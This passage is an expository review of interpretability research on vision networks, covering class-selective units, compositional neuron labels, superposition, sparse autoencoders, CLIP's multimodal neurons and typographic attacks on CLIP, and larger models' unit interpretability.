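They first compared whole layers using canonical correlation analysis, a method that ignores rotations and other reversible linear changes. Even two networks trained in the same way differ somewhat, so if the penalty only rotated the axes, a penalised network should differ from an ordinary one about as much as from another penalised one. Penalised networks differed more from ordinary networks than from each other at every penalty strength except the weakest in ResNet18. This shows that the penalty did more than rotate the layer, but not that the extra change was a loss of selectivity.

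In the other, more direct check, they searched for the rotation of each layer that produced the highest mean selectivity, then measured it on new pictures. That selectivity fell as the penalty increased, so selectivity had not merely moved to other axes. They call the result an upper bound, although the search can miss a better rotation.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest selectivity they could find hardly changed with the penalty. The checks are good evidence that selectivity fell in the earlier layers, but near the output it may mostly have moved to combinations of units. Any accurate network must have some selectivity near the output, because each output unit is a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. If those sums separate the classes, the layer contains directions that are selective for classes, even if none of its individual units are.

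### "Not needed" and "not used"

These results show that a network can classify pictures with very little class selectivity in its units, which refutes the strong claim that recognition requires grandmother cells. But an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. The scene network in the ablation experiments relied on its waterfall unit, even if another network could learn to recognise waterfalls without one. The penalty experiments therefore can't refute a grandmother-cell theory of what ordinary networks use.

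The index also measures selectivity only for classes, not for concepts such as fur. In a test with 200 classes, a unit that responded equally to 100 classes of furry things and never to anything else would be a perfect fur detector, but its class selectivity index would be only 0.34, almost exactly the average in the ordinary ResNet18. A unit that detected something equally common in every class, such as a colour, could have an index of zero.

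A strong penalty must therefore weaken many concept units too, because most concepts are more common in some classes than in others. But a moderate penalty, like the one that improved ResNet18, still allows many of them. Dissecting the penalised networks would show how many concept detectors remained.

The networks and pictures were also small, and Leavitt and Morcos note that their findings might not extend beyond image classification. Selective units might be more useful to a network that has to separate more classes or find several objects in the same picture. In the word-memory networks that Bowers and colleagues studied, for example, letter units appeared only when the network had to hold several words at once.

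### Selective units at the start of training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. They studied ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, which have four large groups of layers, called modules. In all four modules, the class selectivity index rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training pictures). Over the next few epochs it fell again in the first three modules but stayed at about 0.7 in the last.

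Ranadive and colleagues then penalised selectivity in the first three modules, using Leavitt and Morcos's method with a strong penalty (α = −20).

| When the penalty applied | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the start | Clearly lower, with no recovery in 60 epochs |
| From epoch 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 onward | Almost none |
| During the first four epochs only | Lower at first, but recovered by about epoch 20 |

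They conclude that selective units in these modules are critical early in training and are later only a remnant of that stage. "Critical" seems too strong, because the network in the last row of the table missed the early rise in selectivity and eventually caught up. It may have learned selective units once the penalty ended, though, so this doesn't show that training can do without them entirely. A strong penalty may also disrupt a nearly random network in ways besides reducing selectivity. Rewarding selectivity in the first epochs also did harm, and a weak penalty from the start made little difference.

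Ranadive and colleagues propose that selective units provide a crude shortcut. In the first epochs, the early and late modules respond to pictures in similar ways, and a ResNet has connections that let information skip layers. A unit in an early module that responds most strongly to one class could therefore influence the answer almost directly. The shortcut would become less useful as the later layers learn better ways to classify the pictures. The similarity between modules fits this account, but the researchers did not test the shortcut itself.

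The experiment never penalised selectivity in the last module, so it can't show whether a network trained on ImageNet could do well without selective units near its output. Those units mattered in the finished network. In the last module, removing the most selective units first did more damage than removing units at random, but in the other three modules it did less.

Selective units can also be a reasonable solution to the task. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) describes hidden units that each specialise in one cluster of artificial data, where every cluster has its own rule for predicting the answer. A unit that responds to only one cluster can apply that cluster's rule without interfering with the others.

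### Training networks to have single-concept units

Rewarding the selectivity index damaged networks, but other ways of encouraging selective units have cost much less. Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, gave every pair of a class and a filter in the last convolutional layer a "gate", a number between 0 and 1 that the network learned. In some epochs, training used gated activations:

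gated activation = gate for the picture's correct class and this filter × activation

In the epochs that used gates, a filter whose gate for "plane" was 0 couldn't help recognise planes. A penalty kept most gates near zero, so each filter served only one or a few classes. In the other epochs the network trained normally, and it ran without gates when tested.

A ResNet20 trained this way on CIFAR-10 was 91.9 per cent accurate, compared with 91.7 per cent after ordinary training. On ImageNet, a ResNet18 reached 67.8 per cent instead of 69.8. When Liang and colleagues removed the filters assigned to planes from the CIFAR-10 network, it could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the tenth of its filters that responded most to planes. The same design can therefore concentrate a class in a few units or spread it out, with almost equal accuracy.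 Even in the gated networks, each class typically had about six of the layer's 64 filters to itself, while about four were shared by several classes.

Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, obtained selective units without assigning them to classes. They widened the output layer of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, from 768 to 55,296 units and replaced negative values with zero. After training, a typical picture activated fewer than 1 per cent of the units.

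The sparse model's average accuracy on six classification tests rose from 75.1 to 75.6 per cent, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.0 to 77.1 per cent. It was also worse at finding the right picture for a caption, succeeding 43.7 per cent of the time instead of 45.5. Qin and colleagues suggest this is because the model concentrates on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things.

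In smaller experiments, Qin and colleagues found that replacing negative values with zero reduced accuracy unless they also widened the layer, as one would expect of a sparse code. The wider layer adds 14 per cent to the number of weights in the part of the model that processes pictures, and they don't know whether the gains come from sparsity or from the extra weights.

One of the sparse units seemed to respond only to the name and pictures of the footballer David Beckham. Earlier in training, it had responded most to goatees and then to the actor Ryan Gosling. But Qin and colleagues identified it from the words and pictures that activated it most, and the monarch butterfly neuron in AlexNet looked equally selective by that standard. Another unit responded to both dog roses and rose hips.

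Changing how a network organises its units can make a class depend more on a small group of them without making the units more selective. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, arranged the units of a vision transformer on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 61.2 to 59.6 per cent. On a scale where 1 is perfectly selective for a class, the average unit scored 0.236, compared with 0.234 without the penalty. The 16 units that responded most to a class had 2.8 times as much influence on the network's answer as 16 random units, up from 1.7 times without the penalty.

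*DUNE* (2026) describes a way to make units purer after training, also without changing what the network computes. The method takes a unit with several meanings and examines which units in the previous layer drive it on different pictures. If one group drives it for dogs and another for cupcakes, the method replaces it with two units, one connected to each group. Adding their outputs gives back the original activation exactly, so accuracy can't change, but the network ends up with more units.

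Some researchers have tried to improve networks by discouraging single-concept units instead. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of research on how networks work internally, calls it unsettled whether encouraging or discouraging such units is better. Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, suspected that large networks do well partly because they have fewer of them. During extra training, they looked for units whose activation was unusually far from its average, replaced that activation with the average, and adjusted the weights to weaken such extreme responses. Three sizes of a vision transformer gained between 0.1 and 0.3 points on ImageNet.

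The evidence that purer units were the problem is weak. An unusually high activation shows only that a unit rarely responds so strongly, and the unit may still respond to several things. The measured effect was also tiny, about 0.013 per cent per training step. When Wang and colleagues tested two simpler methods on the largest network, both slightly increased the measure. Yet these methods improved the two smaller networks by 0.1 to 0.2 points, almost as much as the method designed to reduce the measure.

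## Are concepts better captured by combinations of units than by single ones?

Single units match more concepts than random directions do, but a stricter test is to compare a dog unit with the best combination of units for detecting dogs. If the combination does much better, the layer's information about dogs isn't confined to one unit. Researchers have also looked for single units that help to represent several things.

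### Fitting a combination to each concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, learned a separate combination of AlexNet's filters for each of 682 Broden concepts. As in network dissection, they counted a filter as active at a position if its activation there was among its highest 0.5 per cent. They then gave every filter in a layer a weight for the concept and calculated:

score at a position = sum of the weights of all active filters

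The combination marks every position with a score above zero. Suppose the weights for "dog" are 2 for a snout filter, 1 for a fur filter and −3 for a wheel filter. A position where only the fur filter is active scores 1, so the combination marks it as dog. If the wheel filter is active there too, the score is −2 and the position stays unmarked.

Training adjusted the weights to make the marked positions fit people's outlines of the concept. Fong and Vedaldi then compared each combination on new pictures with the single filter that had matched the concept best on the training pictures. On average, the combinations scored two to four times as high as these single filters in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as high in networks trained without them. Fong and Vedaldi take this difference as a sign that networks trained without labels spread concepts over more filters. That would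 also help explain why network dissection found so few object detectors in them.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, combinations of filters did at least as well as the best single filter for 76 per cent of concepts. Most of the other concepts had very few training examples or covered less than 1 per cent of a picture, so the combinations may have done worse because of poor fitting rather than a limitation of the layer.

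Part of the gain comes from how the test works. A single filter is active at only 0.5 per cent of positions, so its IoU can't exceed 0.05 for a concept that covers a tenth of all pixels. A combination can join the active regions of many filters and cover far more. This probably helps explain why combinations did up to four times as well as single filters for some colours, which often cover large areas. The test also used only pictures that contained the concept. A dog combination therefore had to separate dogs from their surroundings but not from cats, and its weights were much like those for "cat" (a similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction).

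A further experiment avoids both problems. Fong and Vedaldi trained classifiers to decide whether a picture contained a concept, using each filter's average activation over the whole picture, and tested them on equal numbers of pictures with and without it. For 88 per cent of concepts, a classifier using all the filters in the last convolutional layer did at least as well as one using a single filter. The advantage of combinations is therefore real, as Agrawal and colleagues had found for the PASCAL classes.

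Most concepts didn't need the whole layer, though. When Fong and Vedaldi kept only the filters with the largest weights and retrained, outlining worked best with about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Sixteen filters are about 6 per cent of the layer, which is close to the share in VGG-16, where each scene's 20 most important units made up 4 per cent. Deciding whether a concept was present took more filters, about 15 for scenes and up to 50 for most other types.

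The same filter was often the best one for several concepts. One filter in the last convolutional layer seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals and helped to outline sheep, horses and cows. Some sharing was unavoidable, since there were 682 concepts and only 256 filters. But the concepts were also spread unevenly, and many filters were not the best for any concept.

Fong and Vedaldi also examined pictures with weaker responses. The best dog filter scored zero on many pictures of dogs, usually because its activation never reached the threshold. For dogs and airplanes, combinations of filters gave recognisable outlines even in most of their weaker cases.

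### Fitting several concepts to one unit

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, still labeled individual units, but with logical formulas that combine concepts, such as "(water or river) and not blue". The search starts with the ten single concepts that best match a unit, adds another concept to each with "and", "or" or "and not", and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU. It repeats the last two steps until the formulas reach a chosen length.

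Across the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, the average IoU was 0.059 with one concept, as in ordinary network dissection, and 0.099 with up to ten. One unit's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17. The unit apparently responded to sports grounds in general, so the single label was much too narrow.

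Mu and Andreas then examined 128 random units and their formulas by hand:

| What the formula described | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts with related names | 50 | various towers |
| Concepts with unrelated names but a common look | 28 | cradle, bus or fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | water or river, but not blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | – |

The cradles, buses and fire escapes all have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label. A unit with an odd list of labels can therefore be responding to a single visual feature, and some of the 40 units in the last row may respond to one that nobody noticed. Even so, 31 per cent is a large share for a layer so close to the output.

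A longer formula can raise the IoU without describing the unit much better. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, compared single labels with three-concept formulas in a ResNet18. The average IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of a unit's active region that its label covered rose only from 14 to 15 per cent, so most of what the units responded to remained unexplained.

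The search can also miss the best formula, because it discards all but a few candidates at every step. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula of a given length. When concepts could overlap, as "cat" and "black" do, 10 to 40 per cent of the formulas found by the earlier search were not the best.

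These formulas describe only a unit's strongest responses. La Rosa and colleagues divided each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and found a formula for each range. About 85 per cent of units had labels that seemed unrelated to one another, compared with the 31 per cent Mu and Andreas found. One unit matched windmills in one range, closets in another and amusement parks in a third.

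The higher figure probably exaggerates how many things a unit represents. For 93 per cent of units, the formula for the weakest range of activations was a default label such as "black or blue or grey", which the method also gives to units in untrained networks. La Rosa and colleagues also point out that judging whether labels are related is subjective. They found that 15 per cent of units responded to related concepts at every activation strength.

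### Polysemantic units

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To find out whether these have something in common, they generated pictures that activated the unit as strongly as possible. The pictures showed whiskered faces, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, with no shared shape or texture.

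Units with several meanings make a network hard to follow from one layer to the next. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

By contrast, each unit in one early family in GoogLeNet detects curves at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues tested these units with photographs, artificial curves and rotated pictures, and examined the weights that produce their responses. They then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is far stronger evidence for a single-concept unit than the pictures that activate a unit most, though Olah and colleagues accept that the units may have rare or weak responses to other things, and a curve is a much simpler concept than a particular person such as a grandmother.

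GoogLeNet's treatment of cars suggests that polysemantic units can form even after a network has learned to separate two things. One of its middle layers has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equivalent unit. Instead, the car unit feeds into several units that mainly detect dogs, mixing cars and dogs again.

Olah and colleagues suggest that a network can save units by using one unit for several concepts, which they call superposition. A picture rarely shows a dog and a car in the same place, so later layers can usually determine which of them activated a shared unit. The researchers' evidence is a single case study, but a small network can show why superposition might be useful.

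### Three features in two dimensions

*Toy Models of Superposition* studies networks that have to store a list of features in a smaller number of units and then recover it. The simplest useful case has three features, A, B and C, and two units. With one unit per feature, the network would have to ignore one of them. It can instead give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two:

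A = (1, 0)

B = (−0.5, 0.87)

C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store several features, the network adds up their directions. To recover a feature, it multiplies the stored values by that feature's direction, adds the products and applies a nonlinearity that replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. The nonlinearity sets the two negative totals to zero, so the network recovers the features perfectly.

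The trouble starts when features occur together:

| Features present | Recovered A | Recovered B | Recovered C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two features are present, each is read out at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and the result looks the same as if none were present. This is a form of the superposition catastrophe that Bowers and colleagues described in their word-memory networks.

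The value of the triangular arrangement depends on how often features coincide. Suppose that each feature is present or absent independently of the others, and that the error is the squared error summed over the three features. If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, two or more coincide in only 0.7 per cent of cases. The average error is then about 0.004 for the triangle, compared with 0.05 for a network that stores A and B perfectly and drops C. If each feature is present half the time, the average error is 0.56 for the triangle and 0.50 for the network that drops C. Superposition therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

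The nonlinearity matters just as much. For a network without one, *Toy Models of Superposition* gives a loss with two parts:

loss ≈ sum over features of (1 − length²)² + sum over ordered pairs of features of (overlap)²

Here all the features are equally important, "length" is the length of a feature's direction, and "overlap" is the dot product of two directions. The first part of the loss penalizes features that aren't stored, and the second penalizes interference between those that are. Dropping one feature adds 1 to the loss. The triangle has six ordered pairs with an overlap of −0.5, which add 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. Without a nonlinearity to remove the negative totals, storing the extra feature therefore gives a higher loss than dropping it.

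When the features in these small networks were sparse enough, training produced such arrangements, including a pentagon for five features in two dimensions. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where their interference does the least harm. This fits the idea that cars and dogs share units because they rarely appear in the same place.

Results from these networks may not apply to GoogLeNet. The researchers chose the features and how often each occurred, but nobody knows all the features in a photograph. The two units in the example can also take negative values, unlike most convolutional units. Superposition is a good explanation of why polysemantic units might form, but finding a unit that responds to both cats and cars doesn't prove that superposition caused it.

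### Searching for directions without labels

If a layer stores features in superposition, its single units are the wrong place to look for them. *Net2Vec* can find a direction only for a concept that someone has labelled. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Heap and colleagues applied to language models, needs no labels. It computes a long list of features from a layer's activity, then rebuilds the activity from that list:

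feature's activity = max(0, bias + weighted sum of the layer's units)

rebuilt activity = sum of each feature's activity × its direction

loss = squared error of the rebuilt activity + penalty × total activity of all features

The original network doesn't change. Training adjusts only the autoencoder's weights and directions, and the penalty favours rebuilding each pattern from a few features.

In the triangle, suppose that only B is present, so the two units have activities of −0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder whose features lie along the unit axes (in both directions) needs two features to represent this, with a total activity of 1.37. An autoencoder with a feature that points along B needs only that one, with an activity of 1. The penalty therefore pushes the autoencoder towards the directions in which the network stored the features, provided that the features are sparse. Researchers can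 then label each feature as they would label a unit.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a comparison of large vision models, uses sparse autoencoders for this reason and criticises network dissection for examining only single units. But using sparse autoencoders assumes that their features capture concepts better than single units do, which has to be shown by comparing the two.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*, made such a comparison using a related method. It sorts the activity at each position in a layer into overlapping groups, each defined by a direction and a threshold, rather than rebuilding the layer's activity. Training favours clearly separated groups, with each position in only a few of them. The method also uses the network's predictions, on the assumption that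 they should be uncertain when every concept is ambiguous.

Each concept gets two directions, because the direction that a concept adds to a layer may not be the best one for detecting it. Suppose that dogs activate units 1 and 2 equally, while grass activates only unit 2. A dog then adds the direction (1, 1), but the best way to detect dogs is to look at unit 1 alone, since unit 2 also responds to grass. The detecting direction shows where the concept is in a picture, and the added direction shows how the network's answer changes as the amount of the concept changes.

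Doumanoglou and colleagues used Broden's pictures, without their labels, to learn 512 pairs of directions for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes. They then dissected the detecting directions in the same way as units. Of these 512 directions, 407 passed the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04, and together they matched 269 different concepts.

In the same layer, 414 of the 512 single units qualified as detectors, slightly more than among the learned directions, but they matched only 204 concepts because more of them shared a label. The learned directions added 30 scenes, 23 objects and a few concepts of other types. Principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which activity varies most, did worse than the single units, giving only 180 detectors for 63 concepts.

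The table compares units with learned directions in five networks, using as many directions as units in each network. Precision and recall are averages over all the detectors, calculated from positions in the pictures rather than whole pictures.

| Network | Precision, units | Precision, directions | Recall, units | Recall, directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
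| EfficientNet | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| VGG16 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| ResNet50 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The learned directions make fewer false detections than the units, though the gain in VGG16 is small. They still miss at least four-fifths of their concept. A second version of the method reached its best recall, 0.31, in Inception-v3. The average learned direction meets Gale and colleagues' minimum precision for an object detector but falls far short of their minimum recall.

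The precision figures are probably more useful for comparing units with directions than as absolute values. For the ResNet18 directions, a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.20 would imply an IoU of about 0.19, but the average IoU was 0.10, so the two measurements must count positions differently.

Purer directions weren't always more important to the network. Doumanoglou and colleagues shifted the layer's activity along each direction and measured how much the class probabilities changed. In ResNet18, the learned directions had somewhat less effect than single units, averaging 0.63 compared with 0.69. In VGG16, they had slightly more. Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest that a direction with a clear meaning may affect only a few classes, which would lower its average.

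### Would the method find sparse features anywhere?

A method that penalises activity will return features that are rarely active, whether or not the network uses them. This objection is serious because Heap and colleagues found interpretable features in language models with random weights.

In ResNet18, a position belonged to 1.28 of the learned groups on average, compared with 1.79 for units. This difference is weak evidence about the network, because the training directly rewarded placing each position in few groups. The higher precision is better evidence that the directions correspond to something people recognise, because the training never used Broden's labels and so couldn't have directly improved the match with them. But the directions had an advantage over the units, because Doumanoglou and colleagues fitted them to pictures from the collection they used for testing.

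The number of concepts matched also depends on how many directions the researchers ask for. In ResNet18, the method matched 194 concepts with 384 directions, 223 with 448, and 269 with 512. The figure of 269 therefore can't be read as the number of concepts that the layer represents.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with three known concepts, and it recovered all three perfectly. This shows that it can find the right directions when they exist. But they generated the data by adding up concept directions, so the test can't show that real networks store concepts that way. A more direct check would be to run the same search on an untrained ResNet18 and count how many directions pass.

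Broden's limited list of labels is a further problem, and *Capability ≠ Interpretability* reports that matching a labelled concept and being understandable to people don't always go together. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a score that needs no labels. The score measures how similar pairs of pictures are, giving more weight to pictures that activate the feature strongly. Unlike a gallery of top pictures, it covers a large and varied collection. But it measures only how similar the pictures that activate the feature are, so a feature that responded to one in twenty monarch butterflies and to nothing else would get a high score.

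### Is a direction localist?

A direction, like a unit, gives one number for each position in a picture. Oikarinen and colleagues use the word "unit" for single neurons, directions and the features of sparse autoencoders, which makes sense for testing labels because the same measures work for all three.

Capturing a concept doesn't make a direction localist, however. Even in a fully distributed code, a suitable weighted sum of units can often pick out each object. If that were enough, "localist" would mean only that a simple classifier can find the information, and almost every code would qualify. In a localist code, under Bowers's definition, an observer can interpret one unit's output without looking at the others. To measure a direction, the observer needs the output and weight of every unit that contributes to it.

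*Toy Models of Superposition* calls a representation "linear" if each feature has a direction, and "basis-aligned" if each of those directions runs along the axis of a single unit. Only a basis-aligned representation is localist in Bowers's sense. If each direction involves just a few units, the representation is partly aligned and close to a sparse code. The 8 to 16 filters that worked best for most parts and objects in *Net2Vec* fit this description better than either extreme.

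Removing the unit for A from a localist code leaves B and C intact, but removing everything along A's direction in the triangle reduces the recovered strength of B or C by a quarter, even when A is absent. Features in superposition therefore can't be removed one at a time without affecting others, even if each direction represents a single feature.

A code can also change from one layer to the next, because each filter computes a weighted sum of the units below it. A filter whose weights match the direction for cars combines the activity of those units into a single car unit. GoogLeNet does the opposite when it passes the output of its car unit to a group of dog units, so its code for cars is close to localist in one layer and distributed in the next.

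## Do newer and larger vision networks come closer to grandmother cells?

AlexNet and the scene networks learned from lists of at most 1,000 labels, none of which named an individual person. Internet captions do name people, as well as film characters, cities and brands. Training on captions therefore favors learning about particular individuals, which a grandmother cell in the original sense would require.

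### A unit for Spider-Man

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such units in CLIP, which has one part that processes pictures and another that processes text. Training pushes the two parts to give similar outputs for a picture and its caption, and different outputs for mismatched pairs. In the versions they studied, the picture part was a convolutional ResNet, and they concentrated on its last convolutional layer.

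One unit there responds to Spider-Man. The table compares it with the Halle Berry neuron from the 2005 recordings and with a person unit in GoogLeNet.

| Pictures of | Halle Berry neuron | Spider-Man unit in CLIP | Person unit in GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people or things | Berry, in and out of costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | Faces of people in general |
| Drawings | Berry | Spider-Man comics, spider icons | No significant response |
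| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and some others | No significant response |

The GoogLeNet unit detects faces only as they look in photographs. The Spider-Man unit responds to the printed word "spider" as well as to pictures of the superhero, although the two look nothing alike, and in this respect it resembles the human neuron. It isn't exclusive to Spider-Man, because it also responds to real spiders, but the human neuron may not be exclusive either.

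In a sample of 50 units from this layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76 per cent interpretable. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, and the team couldn't interpret the remaining 6 per cent. Some of the mixed units seem to depend on spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which suggests that the network can read.

### One unit from its strongest response to its weakest

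These judgements relied on the images that activated each unit most, which can be misleading, as the monarch neuron in AlexNet showed. Goh and colleagues therefore examined a few units more closely, including one that responds to Donald Trump. They divided the range between its lowest and highest activation into equal steps and took the same number of images from each step, about 650 in all. They had to run millions of images through the network to fill the most extreme steps. A person then sorted the 650 images into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit.

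Over 90 per cent of the pictures that activated the unit by more than 30 standard deviations were related to Trump. The unit responds to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Its activation is most negative for Martin Luther King, rainbow flags, the video game Fortnite and musicians such as Eminem.

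This is a much better test than a gallery of top pictures, but *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* acknowledges that the test measures precision and not recall. Suppose a million pictures include 100 of Trump, and the unit responds strongly to ten of those and weakly to the other 90. Nearly all of the million pictures activate the unit weakly, so the 90 missed ones would make up fewer than one in 10,000 of the weak responses, and a small sample of weak responses would almost certainly contain none of them.

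To test the unit's response to particular people directly, the team searched the internet for photographs of Trump and ten other public figures speaking at a microphone. Trump's photographs activated the unit most. But the team kept only photographs that showed the face clearly, which are probably the easiest to recognise, and reported no recall figure to compare with the monarch neuron's.

Another unit, for a region of Africa, shows why the weaker responses matter. It responds most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its moderate responses are much more common and seem to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

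### Most people don't have a unit

Goh and colleagues decided against the name "grandmother neurons" because the units also respond to associated things, as the Jennifer Aniston neuron did to Lisa Kudrow. They found no unit for Aniston in CLIP, but they found one for *Friends* that responds to her.

CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise by combinations of units; the Trump unit, for example, helps to represent Pence. Trump was the only person for whom the team found a unit in every version of CLIP they examined. Places can be even harder to trace to particular units. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that CLIP could often tell that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco unit and no simple combination of units, such as "California" and "city", that would explain this.

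Combinations with a clear meaning can consist of very few units. To represent "jealous", CLIP combines a unit for success with one for grumpiness, and for "bored" it combines the grumpiness unit with one for relaxation. When the team raised the activation of the main unit for an emotion while CLIP processed a blank picture, the score for the matching word went up, so the model does use these units. A classifier limited to an average of three units per ImageNet category had the right answer among its top five guesses 56.4 per cent of the time. This accuracy is low by modern standards but remarkably high for so few units, and it suggests a sparse code made of fairly abstract parts.

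### Fooling CLIP with a written word

If a unit responds to a written word as it does to the thing the word names, writing that word on a picture should mislead the network. Goh and colleagues tested this by printing a short text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, which changed about 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels. They counted an attack as successful if the network's top prediction became the category the text suggested.

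| Added text | Intended wrong answer | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

Without the text, the network classified 74.2 per cent of pictures correctly. Handwritten notes stuck on real objects often worked as well.

The team found three of these texts ("trash", "meow" and "$$$") by looking for units that respond to writing, so the attacks confirmed predictions based on single units. This is good evidence that the invariance is real, meaning that words and objects affect the network's answer in similar ways. It doesn't prove that one unit is responsible, because the text may activate many others. The team doesn't report repeating the attacks with the unit switched off.

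The units' impressive ability to respond to both an object and its written name also causes this weakness. If a unit responds equally to a rubbish bin and to the word "trash", later layers can't use that unit to distinguish them. The person unit in GoogLeNet doesn't have this weakness because it barely responds to text.

### Are units in larger networks easier to understand?

Units in larger networks might be easier to understand, because a network with more units has less need to use each one for several things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this with more than 1,900 participants in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. For each unit, a participant saw nine pictures that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant then chose which of two further pictures activated the unit more, with a 50% chance of guessing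 correctly.

The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. They also included a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them together. Two were trained on 400 million captioned pictures instead of about a million labelled ones. The researchers chose 84 units at random from various layers of each network, and about 30 people judged each unit.

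Participants answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time, with little difference between networks. They did worse on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer than on GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the test. They did no better on networks with more weights or more training images.

Even the 80 per cent score came from an easy test, in which the two pictures were among those that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When the team repeated the test on two networks with slightly less extreme pairs, performance dropped sharply, even though the more activating picture still ranked around the 99th percentile. Knowing what a unit's top pictures have in common apparently doesn't help much in predicting its other strong responses.

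The task doesn't measure exclusivity directly, because a unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts could score well if the nine reference pictures included both. But units that became much more like grandmother cells would probably also become at least somewhat easier to predict.

Human judgements are expensive, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a model that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. The resulting scores for individual units had a correlation of 0.80 with the human scores, close to the maximum of about 0.82 that noise in the human scores allowed. The researchers applied this method to more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate networks tended to have units that were less interpretable.

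These averages are compatible with what Goh and colleagues found, because they studied one late layer. In the 2023 experiment, units in later layers were easier to understand than those in earlier ones in both networks trained on captions. This trend was much weaker in networks of the same designs trained on ImageNet. Richer data may therefore make late layers easier to understand and early layers harder, leaving the average unchanged.

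### A shrinking share of purer units

An average can also hide differences between groups of units. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied "Rosetta Neurons", units that have a counterpart in another network. They compared the activations of two vision networks on the same 50,000 pictures and kept a pair of units if each was the other's best match. The networks were transformers with 80 million to 5 billion weights, including OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2 (which learned from pictures without captions).

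The number of matched units followed a power law:

matched units = c × (number of units)^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

If α is 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many matched units, so the matched share is about 60 per cent lower. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend.

Dravid and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 the 20 pictures that activated each unit most and asked whether the pictures shared a single visual feature. In larger networks, more of the matched units passed this test and fewer of the others did. So the average unit can become harder to understand even as the matched units become easier.

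They explain the split as competition for a limited number of units. In their model, a network gains more by giving a unit of its own to an important feature than to an unimportant one, but making an already pure unit purer helps less and less. If the importance of the feature ranked r is proportional to r^(−β), the best division is:

purity of feature r = (R / r)^β − 1 if r is below the cut-off R, and 0 otherwise

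Suppose β is 2 and the cut-off is at rank 10. The fifth feature then has a purity of 3. With 100 times as many units, the cut-off moves to about rank 91 and the purity of the fifth feature rises to about 330. The cut-off rank grows only about ninefold, so most of the added units still carry mixtures of less important features. This accounts for the trend, but the ranking of features is an assumption of the model rather than a measurement.

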